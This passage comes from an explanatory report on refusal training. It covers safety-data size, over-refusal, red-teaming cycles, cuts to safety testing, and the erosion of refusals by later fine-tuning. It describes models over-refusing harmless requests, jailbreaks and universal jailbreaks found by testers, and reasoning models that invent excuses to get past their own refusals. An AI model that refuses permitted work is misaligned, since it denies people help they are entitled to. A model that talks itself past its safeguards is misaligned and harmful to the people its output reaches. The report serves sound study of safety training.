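where *h* is how harmful the request looks to the model and *b* is its general readiness to refuse. Pretraining supplies most of *h*, and a few examples are enough to raise *b*. The values of *h* below are invented, using the fake bank message again.

| Request | *h* | Chance of refusal at *b* = −6 | Chance of refusal at *b* = −3 |
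|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for the fake message | 9 | 95% | over 99% |
| Customer asking whether a message is genuine | 5 | 27% | 88% |
| Request for the fake message, disguised by a jailbreak | 4 | 12% | 73% |
| Cake recipe | 0 | under 1% | 5% |

Raising *b* stops most of the jailbreaks, but the model then refuses even more of the worried customers, because their question looks more harmful to it than the disguised request. No value of *b* makes the model refuse the disguised request and answer the customers. The developer has to change *h* so that the model recognises both the harm in the disguised request and the customers' purpose. This probably takes more examples, or better ones, than changing the model's general readiness to refuse, because the model has to learn something new about requests.

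### Shallow refusals

A refusal is shallow if it depends on superficial features of the request or of the answer's opening words. Small safety datasets seem to encourage shallow refusals, because a model trained on a few hundred examples with similar apologies can easily learn to apologize in response to certain words.

Kim and Kim split the standard refusal into a stock statement, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and an explanation of what is wrong with the request. They trained separate copies on the statement alone, the explanation alone, and both. With 256 examples, the Llama version trained on both parts answered 40% of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The version trained on explanations alone answered 65%, or 75% when each explanation named the specific act, such as counterfeiting money, instead of referring to "such a request". All of these versions still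 refused at least 94% of plain harmful requests.

The wording mattered more as the safety set grew. When the set increased from 256 examples to 2,048, the share of harmless questions answered by the Llama version trained on stock statements fell from 46% to 18%. The version trained on explanations stayed at about 65%. Explanations also did better at every size in the other three models, but these models still became more cautious with more data. Bianchi and colleagues had seen over-refusal grow with the number of examples, and these results suggest that repeated apologies caused much of that growth.

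In another test, Kim and Kim attached the stock statement only to training examples that contained a particular word, about 51 of the 256. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless questions about shooting that the model answered fell from 88% to 72%. These questions might be about photography, for example. The share fell for each of the five words they tried, though the smallest drop, six percentage points, amounts to three of the 50 questions for that word. When every safety example instead began by thanking the user for asking, and then gave only the explanation, the model answered fewer harmless questions than it did without the thanks. It had apparently linked the fixed opening, which contains no refusal, with refusing.

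The researchers also blanked out words of harmless questions one at a time to find which word most affected the model's certainty about the first word of its answer. In the version trained on explanations, that word was relevant to the question's meaning in at least 97% of cases. In the version trained on both parts, it was relevant in only about 10% of cases, and more often it was a risky-looking word, such as "kill" in a question about stopping a computer process.

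Bianchi and colleagues had found a similar weakness in how requests were phrased. Models whose safety training used harmful questions ("How do I…?") complied more often with harmful instructions ("Write a guide to…") than models whose safety training used instructions. The requests had the same aims and differed only in grammar, so it isn't surprising that deliberately disguising a request has a larger effect.

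There is only weak evidence that deeper refusals also stop jailbreaks. In Kim and Kim's tests on the harder collections, models trained on explanations alone gave harmful answers about as often as models trained on both parts (20% against 21% for Llama, and 15% against 16% for Mistral). Models trained on the bare statement did worse, at 25% and 27%. Explanations seem to help somewhat, but removing the apology mainly made the models better at recognising harmless requests, and not noticeably better at recognising disguised harmful ones.

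### The price in harmless requests

Larger training sets can greatly increase over-refusal. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues expanded their training data to as many as 100,000 examples for two models. With 50,000, the smaller Llama model refused up to 35% of one collection of harmless but toxic-looking prompts, and 70% of a harder selection. The large Qwen model hardly changed even at 100,000. In the original experiment, the large Llama model became the safest of the four but also the most prone to over-refusal, which began to rise after about 2,000 pairs. The researchers detected refusals by searching for typical phrases, so they may have counted some helpful answers that began with an apology as refusals.

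Over-refusal depends mostly on the mix of examples in the training data. Of the three datasets Li and colleagues compared, WildJailbreak was the only one that reduced over-refusal in both models as its size increased. It includes harmless requests that look harmful, paired with helpful answers, while the two TRIDENT sets have no such examples. Li and colleagues then tested the effect of the mix on Llama, using three training sets of 2,400 examples each. After training on harmful requests only, the model gave unsafe answers to 2% of harmful requests and refused 56% of harmless ones. With half harmful requests and half harmless lookalikes, the figures were 4% and 28%. With lookalikes only, they were 27% and 18%.

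Good examples of harmless prompts that look harmful take some work to make. Li and colleagues had a model rewrite each harmless prompt until a safety classifier flagged it as unsafe, and used the same model in a separate step to check that the prompt was still harmless. A third step produced an answer that helped with the innocent part and avoided any risky part. A professional reviewer approved 91% of a sample of 200 prompts.

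Adding harmless requests that resemble harmful ones to a safety set might look counterproductive if developers measure only attack success, because that measure misses any drop in over-refusal. Li and colleagues' balanced set halved over-refusal but doubled the rate of unsafe answers from 2% to 4%. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advised against mixing general preference data into safety sets, since every proportion they tried made the models less safe. But they didn't test these lookalike requests, and they measured only safety in that test. The trade-off also appears when developers add safety examples during later fine-tuning. *DataRx* (2026) reports that increasing the share of these examples sometimes raised attack success.

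### Where a budget cut would matter

The share of plain harmful requests that a model answers falls steeply over the first few hundred safety examples and then barely changes. A developer who cuts a set from 10,000 examples to 1,000 would probably see no difference in a test of plain requests, but a cut from 300 to 30 could seriously weaken refusals. The success rate of jailbreaks typically falls fast until about 2,000 examples and slowly after that, although for some models it keeps falling at the same rate. Over-refusal rises with the number of examples if they are all refusals, especially refusals with the same stock apology, but it can fall if the set includes enough harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

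Li and colleagues' results suggest that if a developer randomly kept 2,400 of 19,000 safety examples like those in TRIDENT-Edge, the rate of harmful answers to plain requests would rise by at most one or two percentage points. For jailbreaks, the rate would rise by about one point for Llama and nearly five for Qwen, whose rate would increase by half. If the developer instead took a balanced set and replaced the harmless lookalikes with the same number of refusals, over-refusal would double, but harmful answers would become rarer. A company that reported only harmful answers could then present the change as a safety improvement without disclosing the increase in over-refusal.

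How much a developer saves by using fewer examples depends on who writes them. Li and colleagues' 2,400 examples took one hour of processor time to train on, and they put the full WildJailbreak set at 289 hours. Even that is trivial next to the cost of building a large model. If people write the examples at twelve minutes each, 19,000 take 3,800 hours and 2,400 take 480. That difference would matter to a small company, but a large developer has little financial reason to go below the point where the plain-request curve flattens.

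These thresholds may be too low for a developer with a large general training set. Kim and Kim's 256 safety examples made up a fifth of their mixture, and Bianchi and colleagues' 500 made up about 2%. In Meta's experiment, the version with 1% of the safety data had about 1,000 safety examples among 900,000 others, or roughly 0.1%. When asked for comedy roast material, that version still produced crude insults, as did the version with 10,000 safety examples. One borderline request is weak evidence, but the result suggests that a number of safety examples that works in a small mixture could have much less effect in a large one. None of these experiments varied the number of safety examples separately from their share of the mixture.

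The jailbreak curve also depends on where the attacks come from. The researchers measured it with collections of known attacks, and the models' training data drew on known attacks too. Ten times as many examples of known attacks may teach a model very little about a new one, and developers can't add examples of an attack until someone has discovered it.

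## What red-teaming adds and what shorter testing loses

Developers find new attacks mostly through red-teaming. At Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, rounds of testing and repair have coincided with large falls in harmful answers, although the companies changed other things at the same time. Since 2025, testers have reported that developers give them less time. Shorter testing should leave more faults in a model, and simple arithmetic shows roughly which ones. However, no public evidence yet connects any specific cut in testing time to weaker refusals in a specific model.

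### From a finding to a repair

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) gives an unusually clear account of the "break-fix" cycle Microsoft used on Phi-3, a family of small open-weight models it released that year. The training team started with public safety datasets, improved them partly by having GPT-4 rewrite answers, and trained several versions of each model on different mixtures. It tested them automatically and sent the most promising ones to a separate red team, which attacked them and reported which attacks worked. The training team then wrote new examples aimed at those faults, trained the model again and sent it back to the red team.

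The red team took its subjects from a company-wide policy. These didn't necessarily match the subjects in the training data, so the red team might notice something the training team had left out. Its testers posed as ordinary users asking directly for something harmful and as users who knew some common jailbreaks. Programs produced many of the attacks and scored the answers, while people corrected the scores and ran some of the longer conversations.

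Suppose the red team finds that a model refuses to write the fake bank message at the start of a conversation but writes it late in a long one. If the developer adds only that conversation to the training data, with a safe answer, the model may learn little more than to refuse that conversation. A careful team also adds many variations, along with long harmless conversations so that the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests in long conversations. After retraining, the team tests the original prompt, some variations left out of the training data, and more harmless conversations. If the model refuses the original but still answers the new variations, the repair has mostly failed.

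All of this takes time after the attack has succeeded. Microsoft's red team spent two weeks testing a later model, Phi-4, according to *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024). The model resisted jailbreaks well, but the testers still found several risky behaviours, which Microsoft addressed with further rounds of safety training. If Microsoft had released the model when the two weeks ended, it would still have had those behaviours.

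A developer can also respond to a finding by adding a filter or postponing the release. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had delayed parts of the development and release of its GPT-6 Astra model for several weeks. It used the time to strengthen and test protections against criminal hacking and against unauthorised actions by the model.

### What repeated rounds have gained

While developing Llama 2-Chat in 2023, Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, election fraud and law, red-team the model in rounds over several months. After each round, it used the testers' conversations as training data. Meta measured progress by how many prompts each tester wrote per hour that produced a violating answer. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the average fell from 1.8 to 0.45.

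Meta also tried old prompts on new versions, and each version resisted, on average, 90% of the prompts that had worked in earlier exercises. If the fourfold improvement came from three equally effective rounds, each would have made new successful prompts about 37% rarer while fixing 90% of the known ones. Most of each round's benefit would have been limited to the prompts used in it, with only some carrying over to new attempts. If Meta had done half as many of these rounds, testers working by hand would have found about 0.9 successful prompts per hour at the end, or one every 67 minutes, which is twice the actual rate.

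Some repairs did correct a whole type of behaviour. Testers noticed that early versions would call a request inappropriate and then carry it out anyway, and later versions stopped doing this.

These figures can't isolate the effect of red-teaming, because Meta was also adding ordinary safety data and changing its training methods. The testers may have become more skilled with practice, which would hide part of the improvement, or they may have run out of ideas, which would exaggerate it.

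Meta made one narrower comparison, between two intermediate versions of the model. Only one version's reinforcement learning had included prompts written to provoke bad answers. That version produced fewer answers with very low safety scores and remained about as helpful. This suggests that adversarial prompts have a separate effect on safety, although Meta's annotators also wrote such prompts during routine data collection, and Meta's own reward model gave the scores.

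For Phi-3, Microsoft reported that several rounds of the break-fix cycle reduced harmful answers by an average of 75% on prompts its red team had used. This figure compares models with and without safety training, so it includes everything the first few hundred safety examples would have achieved without red-teaming. Microsoft says that repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round of training typically can, but this comparison doesn't test that claim. The red team's findings also shaped the training data, so its prompts may be an easier test than new ones.

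Results on Microsoft's other tests were more modest, especially against jailbreaks. Phi-2, the previous model, refused 1.5% of the harmful requests in one public collection, while the three Phi-3 models refused 75% to 97%. But in automated conversations that tried to talk the models out of their safety training, Phi-2 gave a harmful answer in 15% of cases and the Phi-3 models did so in 11% to 12%. The models differ in more than safety training, and the conversation test counts even mild harm, but the pattern is similar to the one for safety examples, where refusals of plain requests improved much more than resistance to jailbreaks.

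Repeated rounds didn't prevent over-refusal either. Phi-3-medium refused 12% of the harmless prompts in the same public collection. A version of Meta's Llama 3 refused only 2% of them, yet it refused slightly more of the harmful ones (82%, against 79% for Phi-3-medium).

### How long experts need to break a model

Testers at the UK AI Security Institute measured how long an expert needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different harmful requests, in two leading models released six months apart. Both tests used requests for help with biological misuse. The expert needed 10 minutes for the earlier model and more than seven hours for the later one, about forty times as long. Once found, the two jailbreaks worked about equally well.

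Part of this increase may have come from fixing faults that were already public. The testers broke the earlier model with a known jailbreak, so the ten minutes covered only finding and applying it. For the later model, they had to invent a new one. A developer could therefore make an expert take much longer to break its model by properly fixing the faults that public jailbreaks exploit, without discovering any attack itself. Better training and new filters also contributed, so the fortyfold figure doesn't isolate the effect of red-teaming.

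OpenAI has since disclosed one of the largest testing efforts for any model. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the models in July, describes automated attacks that used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip, or about four weeks on a thousand such chips. Four private red-teaming organisations also attacked the models and their filters for more than a month, and OpenAI dealt with all their findings before launch.

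Despite this effort, the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests in every round of its own testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to repair each one, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar jailbreaks. This supports the effort view's prediction that new faults keep appearing, and suggests that the repairs were fairly narrow.

The institute's testers had advantages that a criminal wouldn't have. OpenAI showed them the exact wording of its policy, the labels its classifiers gave each message, and the reasoning of the model that checks conversations. Later that month, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, got a very different result with a program that combined known jailbreak techniques in a huge number of ways. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI reports that the program found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol,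 the largest of the three models. It estimates that an attacker using this method would have to spend more than $14,000 to find one, whereas $58 was enough for xAI's Grok 4.5.

The two tests' results are compatible if OpenAI had blocked most combinations of known techniques but not the new ones that well-informed experts could devise. They also show how much a test's failure to find jailbreaks can depend on who runs it. FAR.AI warns that it assumed an attacker who makes little effort, and that expertise raised the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment but gives no spending figures.

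### Repairs to filters and repairs to refusals

A developer can use a red team's findings to improve its filters without much changing the model's own refusals, as OpenAI seems to have done with GPT-5.6. OpenAI tested its best automated jailbreak on a collection of hacking tasks. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83% of the tasks with the jailbreak and almost the same share without it. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks at first and on none after further repairs. Nearly all of the protection against this attack therefore came from the blocking system.

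OpenAI also tested how well the model resisted jailbreaks without those filters, and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as its recent predecessors. The company's most intensive testing campaign came with no clear improvement in trained refusals on this measure, which OpenAI calls directional and not definitive. People using GPT-5.6 through OpenAI's service would still have had better protection than before because of the new filters.

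For Astra, released two months later, OpenAI put more work into the model itself. In the company's tests with hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques. But it also had several extra weeks, a different underlying model and the jailbreaks from earlier campaigns, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from more testing.

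OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the company retested Astra against jailbreaks from previous campaigns and then ran new automated attacks. Among difficult requests from real users and human red-teamers, Astra handled the harmful ones more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refused fewer of the harmless ones. Astra therefore seems to have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more likely to refuse.

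### What a cut leaves unfound

Faults differ greatly in how often they appear, and this determines which ones a shorter test will miss. Suppose a fault appears in a share *p* of all probes, where a probe is one attempt to make the model misbehave. If the probes are independent, the chance that the fault is still unfound after *n* of them is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

The table compares a test of 10,000 probes with one that the developer has cut to 500.

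| How often the fault appears | Chance it stays unfound after 500 probes | Chance it stays unfound after 10,000 probes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | under 0.01% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 85% | 4% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90% |

Both tests find the most common fault and probably miss the rarest, so the cut matters most for faults in between. The longer test is almost certain to find a fault that appears once in 1,000 probes, while the shorter one will probably miss it.

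Suppose a model has ten faults of each kind, and the developer repairs every fault that its testers find. On average, about 9 of the 40 faults remain after 10,000 probes, nearly all of them very rare, and about 25 remain after 500 probes. The difference is larger if faults are weighted by how often they appear. If no two faults appear in the same probe, the remaining ones affect about 0.02% of probes after the long test and 0.9% after the short one, or roughly forty times as many.

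Rare faults matter when a model has many users. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI had it write new answers to a sample of real conversations with an earlier model. OpenAI estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 answers would violate its harassment policy, before any filters. At that rate, a million answers would contain about 86 violations, but a random sample of 500 would have a 96% chance of containing none, and even a sample of 10,000 would have a 42% chance.

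Real red-teaming breaks the formula's assumptions. Probes are rarely independent. A program that words each of 500 ideas in twenty ways makes 10,000 probes, but if all twenty versions of an idea succeed or fail together, it finds no more than it would with 500 probes. However, skilled testers don't probe at random. They notice when a model hesitates and concentrate on that weakness, so they can find a fault in an afternoon that random probing would miss for months. The institute's success against GPT-5.6 is probably an example.

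The formula also counts every fault found as repaired. In practice, a judge may score a harmful answer as harmless, or the retrained model may refuse little beyond the tester's exact prompt. Retraining can also introduce new faults, which a developer won't find if it stops testing after the last repair. The formula leaves out severity too. If testers spend their few remaining days on biological weapons, they may leave more faults in total but fewer that could kill people, so cutting tests for less severe faults first can do much less damage than cutting tests at random.

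### Reports of shorter testing

The best-known report of a cut is the Financial Times's April 2025 article about OpenAI. According to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper spoke to eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* adds that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023. One current tester called the change reckless.

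Testing time fell by more than 95%, from six months to less than a week, but a large automated system can try more attacks in a week than a small team can in six months. OpenAI's reply that automation had made its tests more efficient is therefore a reasonable answer to part of the complaint. The reply is hard to check, because "more efficient" could mean more kinds of attack or just more versions of the same ones. The GPT-5.6 campaign suggests that automation can't yet replace experts entirely, since the institute's testers kept finding jailbreaks despite the 700,000 hours of automated attacks.

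Automation helps less with fixing problems, since each new round of testing has to wait for the retrained model. City AM also reports that OpenAI defended its testing of "near final" models. Testing an unfinished model lets outsiders start earlier and leaves more time to fix problems. But later training can change the model's refusals, so testers need to repeat at least the main tests on the final version.

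Axios reported in July 2026 that, besides having their testing time cut from weeks to days, researchers often had to share one connection to the model, with a limit on requests. The two restrictions compound each other. If the limit allows a team 2,000 requests a day, it can make 6,000 in three days and 42,000 in three weeks. By the formula above, the shorter test has a 55% chance of missing a fault that appears once in 10,000 probes, compared with 1.5% for the longer test.

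Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, told Axios that the underlying problem was testers' dependence on the companies. Developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them and can't easily demand more time. The cuts don't affect all testers. Shortly before Axios published its report, OpenAI gave its four private red-teaming organisations more than a month with GPT-5.6.

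Most of these complaints are about tests of dangerous capability, not tests of refusals. City AM reports that some OpenAI researchers thought the company no longer tested rigorously for the risk that a model could help create biological weapons. Axios mostly describes tests of hacking skill, which are becoming expensive. One company wanted to build a harder test from unpublished software flaws, but a single flaw could cost $50,000 to $100,000. Whether a developer runs such tests doesn't determine whether its model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing message.

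Capability tests can affect refusals indirectly, because developers use them to decide how much protection a model needs. OpenAI's tests showed that Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in well-protected systems. Because of that result, OpenAI put the model in its highest risk category for hacking, which requires stronger safeguards. The work that followed included training Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests more reliably. If a shorter test had missed the capability, OpenAI might have released the model with weaker refusals, even without cutting its refusal testing.

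### Whether weaker refusals followed

Developers sometimes disclose that a new model is less safe than its predecessor on some test, as Google did for Gemini 2.5 Flash in 2025. The table, based on Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash Model Card* (2025), shows changes from Gemini 2.0 Flash in percentage points. In the first three rows, a positive number means more violations of Google's safety policies. In the last row, it means the model got better at following instructions while remaining safe.

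| Automated test | April preview | General release |
|---|---|---|
| Text requests | +4.1 | +8.7 |
| Requests with images | +9.6 | +12.9 |
| Requests in several languages | −0.5 | +1.6 |
| Following instructions safely | +30.1 | +33.5 |

Google explained that it had trained the model to follow instructions better and to answer requests that earlier models had wrongly refused. Its staff read the flagged answers and concluded that nearly all were false alarms or not egregious. The real violations were mostly sexually suggestive or hateful passages that users had explicitly requested, often for fiction. Evaluators outside the development team tested the model with prompts that the developers hadn't seen and found it about as safe as the previous model.

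Google has an interest in this explanation. It also published only the changes in violation rates, so outsiders can't tell whether violations rose from 1% to about 10% or from 30% to about 39%. But the explanation fits the large improvement in following instructions. A lack of testing time fits the results less well, because the general release had more time for testing and repair than the preview but did worse on all three safety tests. Google doesn't mention any reduction in testing, and it lists both human and automated red-teaming among its checks.

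GPT-5.6 got slightly worse on one measure even though OpenAI had tested it more intensively than any earlier model. The share of answers to the most severe biological requests that OpenAI judged unsafe rose from 4.2% for GPT-5.5 to 5.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, while needless refusals of harmless biology requests fell from 8.3% to 1.1%. OpenAI had added training data on requests near the boundary between harmful and harmless, where previous models had been weak. Like Google, it accepted a model that answered more of both harmful and harmless requests.

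None of the reports of shortened testing identifies a model whose refusals became weaker, and neither Google nor OpenAI attributes its regression to a cut. This is weaker evidence that cuts are harmless than it may appear, because developers can disclose only the regressions they find. Google and OpenAI found theirs in testing and then chose to release the models. A cut would most likely do harm by letting a regression go unnoticed before release, so a company that tests less may report fewer regressions than one that tests thoroughly.

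Small regressions are easy to miss. OpenAI estimated from past conversations that the share of answers violating its policy on sexual content would rise from 0.05% with GPT-5.5 to 0.07% with GPT-5.6 Sol. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, a developer would need about 235,000 answers from each model. An automated test with an accurate judge can check that many, but a team of people can't do it in a few days.

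A developer could measure the effect of a budget cut directly. It would keep a copy of the model after each round of repair, then give all the copies, in random order, to testers who had never seen them. If the testers needed two hours to break the copy from week three and four hours to break the copy from week four, the last week of work would have doubled the time an attacker needs. The developer would also have to count needless refusals in every copy.

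## How later training can wear refusals down

A developer can pay for good safety training, test the model thoroughly and still release one with weak refusals, because most models get more training afterwards. The developer might teach its assistant to reason through mathematics problems or to imitate a larger model, and a customer might adapt the finished assistant to its own work. Renewing the safety training each time costs money and delays the release, so it is tempting to skip. In most of the experiments that tested this, refusals weakened, sometimes drastically, even though the new examples contained nothing harmful. (Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can also remove its refusals deliberately.)

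### Why harmless examples weaken refusals

Suppose a bank takes an assistant that reliably refuses to write fake bank messages and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on 15,000 customer questions with helpful answers. Every example teaches the model to help immediately. None contains a harmful request, so if the training disturbs the weights that produce refusals, no example will correct them. The bank will see its customers get better answers, but it may never test whether the model still refuses to write fake messages.

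The chance of a refusal can be modeled as 1 / (1 + e^−(*h* + *b*)), where *h* is how harmful a request looks and *b* is the general readiness to refuse. Training on a helpful answer lowers *b* in proportion to the chance that the model would have refused, while training on a refusal raises *b* in proportion to the chance that it would have complied. At *b* = −6, the model would refuse a cake recipe (*h* = 0) only 0.25% of the time, so each recipe lowers *b* very slightly, but the reductions from thousands of recipes add up. If *b* falls to −9, the model refuses the plain request for a fake message (*h* = 9) half the time instead of 95% of the time. At that point, a single refusal example would raise *b* about as much as 4,000 recipes lower it. Real models have billions of weights that change together, but a similar imbalance may explain why a few safety examples in the later training often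 prevent most of the damage.

Fine-tuned models still seem to recognise harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes fifteen fine-tuned versions of a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. A simple detector that read the model's internal activity at the end of a request separated harmful requests from harmless ones as well after fine-tuning as before. But at the start of the model's response, the detector kept only 60% to 70% of the separation after fine-tuning on general instructions. If this is typical, repairing refusals should be cheap, as the cheap-refusal view predicts.

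### Fine-tuning on ordinary data

In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They took 14,624 examples from each of two public collections of everyday instructions, Dolly and Alpaca, and left out everything related to safety. They trained each model on each collection five times, changing only the random seed, which controls chance elements of training. Then they gave every version 440 harmful requests.

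The models became substantially more likely to comply in all four combinations of model and data, but the size of the increase was much less consistent. After four rounds of training on Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% to 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Even a single fine-tuned model could give opposite answers to the same request, scolding the user one time and writing racist comments the next. A team that trains one model with a safety step and one without could therefore mistake a nine-point difference between seeds for an improvement from the safety step.

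The content of the new data mattered more than the training itself. When the researchers had the Llama model answer the same questions and then trained it on its own answers, harmful answers increased far less. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the versions that Meta and Mistral released without post-training. If the researchers used those versions, part of the increase in harmful answers came from the models learning to follow instructions rather than from losing refusals.

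Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, avoided this problem by doing the safety training themselves. They trained Llama 2's 7-billion-weight base model on 52,000 general conversations plus a varying number of safety examples, then fine-tuned it on two harmless datasets, Alpaca (52,000 instructions) and SAMSum (16,000 chat conversations with summaries). The table shows the percentage of harmful answers. The sets of 1,000 and 5,000 safety examples were chosen at random.

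| Initial safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After Alpaca | After SAMSum | After Alpaca plus 3% safety examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63 | 55 | 56 | 32 |
| 1,000 | 22 | 56 | 49 | 31 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 41 | 37 | 23 |
| 7,774 | 3 | 32 | 30 | 22 |

After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model trained on 1,000 safety examples was no safer than the one trained on none. The safety gains from larger initial sets lasted better. Going from 5,000 examples to 7,774 lowered the harmful rate by three points before fine-tuning and by nine points after it. The main evidence that refusals can be trained with little data comes from curves that flatten after a few hundred or a few thousand examples. Those curves come from models tested right after safety training, so they may understate how much a larger set helps a model that will get more training.

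The timing of the safety examples mattered even more than their number. Adding 3% to Alpaca meant about 1,560 safety examples. With only those and no earlier safety training, the model had the same rate (32%) as with all 7,774 examples before fine-tuning and none during it. On SAMSum, roughly 480 examples added during fine-tuning brought the rate down to 18%, compared with 30% for the 7,774 early ones, and using both brought it to 3%. The late examples came from Bianchi and colleagues' set and the early ones from another source, so differences in quality may explain part of the late examples' advantage.

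Hsiung and colleagues mainly studied whether refusals break more easily when the safety examples resemble the later training data. They expected this, and it was usually true. With 5,000 initial examples and the 3% addition to Alpaca, 28% of answers were harmful with the most similar set, compared with 17% with the least similar. Without the addition the gap was only five points, and with 1,000 initial examples a random set did worse than either. A company that fine-tunes models for customers could choose a starting model to suit each job, but a developer releasing open weights can't know what data other people will use.

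Ham, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough*, found a similar effect of timing in Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. When they trained it on 1,000 safety examples and then on 1,000 school mathematics problems, it gave harmful answers to 4.9% of requests. Using 10,000 safety examples first reduced that to 2.2%. Mixing 1,000 safety examples into the mathematics training reduced it to 0.9%, and the model also solved 48% of the mathematics problems, compared with 43% when the 1,000 examples came first.

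### Choosing a few good examples

If safety examples work best when mixed with the new data, a small team needs to know how few it can use. In *How to Fine-Tune Safely on a Budget*, Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025) trained the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on 20,000 harmless examples from Alpaca mixed with between 50 and 1,000 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples. When trained without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to an estimated 58% of a large collection of jailbreak prompts.

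With randomly chosen examples, the rate was 51% for 50 examples, 27% for 150, 14% for 250 and 7% for 1,000. The researchers found that refusals of harmful requests were more useful than safe but compliant answers or replies to harmless requests. Using only refusals, spread evenly over the kinds of harm, lowered the rate to 20% for 150 examples and 12% for 250. At 1,000 examples, the advantage over random choice was less than one percentage point. Careful selection therefore helps most when the budget is very small, and a team with a thousand examples hardly needs it.

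The paper's headline figure is a reduction of up to 41% in an average harmfulness score with 100 added safety examples. Those were 0.5% of the training data, although the abstract says 0.05%. The main results don't include a score from before fine-tuning, so it isn't clear how much of the model's original safety the examples preserved. The share of safety examples seems to matter as well as the number, because 50 examples among 20,000 had little effect, while 50 among 1,000 had a large effect in an experiment on reasoning models.

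### Reasoning training

Training a model to reason can weaken refusals much more than ordinary fine-tuning does. In each comparison in the table, the same researchers gave a model the same test before and after further training.

| Starting model | Later training | Harmful answers before | Harmful answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B assistant | 1,000 reasoning examples (s1.1) | under 5% | 80% |
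| Qwen 32B assistant | s1.1 | 17% | 60% |
| Qwen 32B assistant | LIMO, another reasoning set | 17% | 30% |
| Qwen3 14B base model | 20,480 mathematics solutions with chains of thought | 20% | 54% |
| Qwen3 14B base model | the same solutions without chains of thought | 20% | 23% |

The first row comes from *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025), the next two from *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), and the last two from *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Only the changes are comparable between studies, because the judges differed greatly in strictness. Yong and Bach counted a mostly unhelpful answer as harmful if it contained one useful detail, while Ren and colleagues counted only answers with the highest harmfulness score.

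Ren and colleagues' pair of models is the most informative. Both versions learned from the same problems and final solutions, so the mathematics can't explain the difference. The examples with chains of thought were much longer, which may have changed the model more, but the models' answers suggest that the chains of thought mattered. In 67% of its responses to harmful requests, the model trained on chains of thought made up an excuse, such as an educational purpose that the user had never mentioned, compared with 31% for the version trained without them and 6% for the base model. As training went on, the rate of harmful responses closely followed the frequency of these excuses (a correlation of 0.98). The researchers suggest that the model had learned to keep looking for a way round obstacles, including its own refusal.

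Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking. They found it in models that had learned to reason from worked examples and in one trained only by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters, and when asked, they still labelled 95% to 99% of the harmful requests as unsafe. To check that the excuses mattered, the researchers regenerated each sentence that contained one until the new sentence did not. The original sentences had moved the model's internal activity towards compliance, but the replacements had almost no effect. Excuses appeared in only 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, so something else must account for the rest. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* describes one possible cause. In several reasoning models, internal signs of a coming refusal lasted through most of the chain of thought and collapsed just before the answer. Disabling a small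 part of the network that caused the collapse reduced the success rate of attacks to below 10% in poorly aligned models.

Yong and Bach also tested two of DeepSeek's distilled models, but they don't say whether the Qwen and Llama 3.1 models used as starting points were assistants or base models. A base model would have had fewer refusals to lose. The s1.1 comparison is better evidence because that model started as an assistant that refused harmful requests.

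### Whether students inherit refusals

Distillation might pass a careful teacher model's refusals on to its student without separate safety training, depending largely on which prompts the teacher responds to.

In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used three pairs of models in which both the teacher and the smaller student already refused harmful requests. Each student trained on the Dolly instructions, none of which were harmful. It learned partly by copying the written answers and partly by matching the probabilities its teacher gave to each word. This training weakened the students' existing refusals instead of passing on the teachers'. On two broad tests, every student gave more harmful answers than before, by between 4 and 35 percentage points. The Gemma student went from 16% to 51% on one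 test, and the Llama student from 12% to 40% on the other.

The damage was smaller when the researchers left out the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply. The Gemma student's rate then rose only to 19%, though the Llama student's still reached 30%, and all three students improved less at following instructions. The researchers attribute most of the damage to the format of the student's training examples. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's rate rose by just two points when only those examples had the markers.

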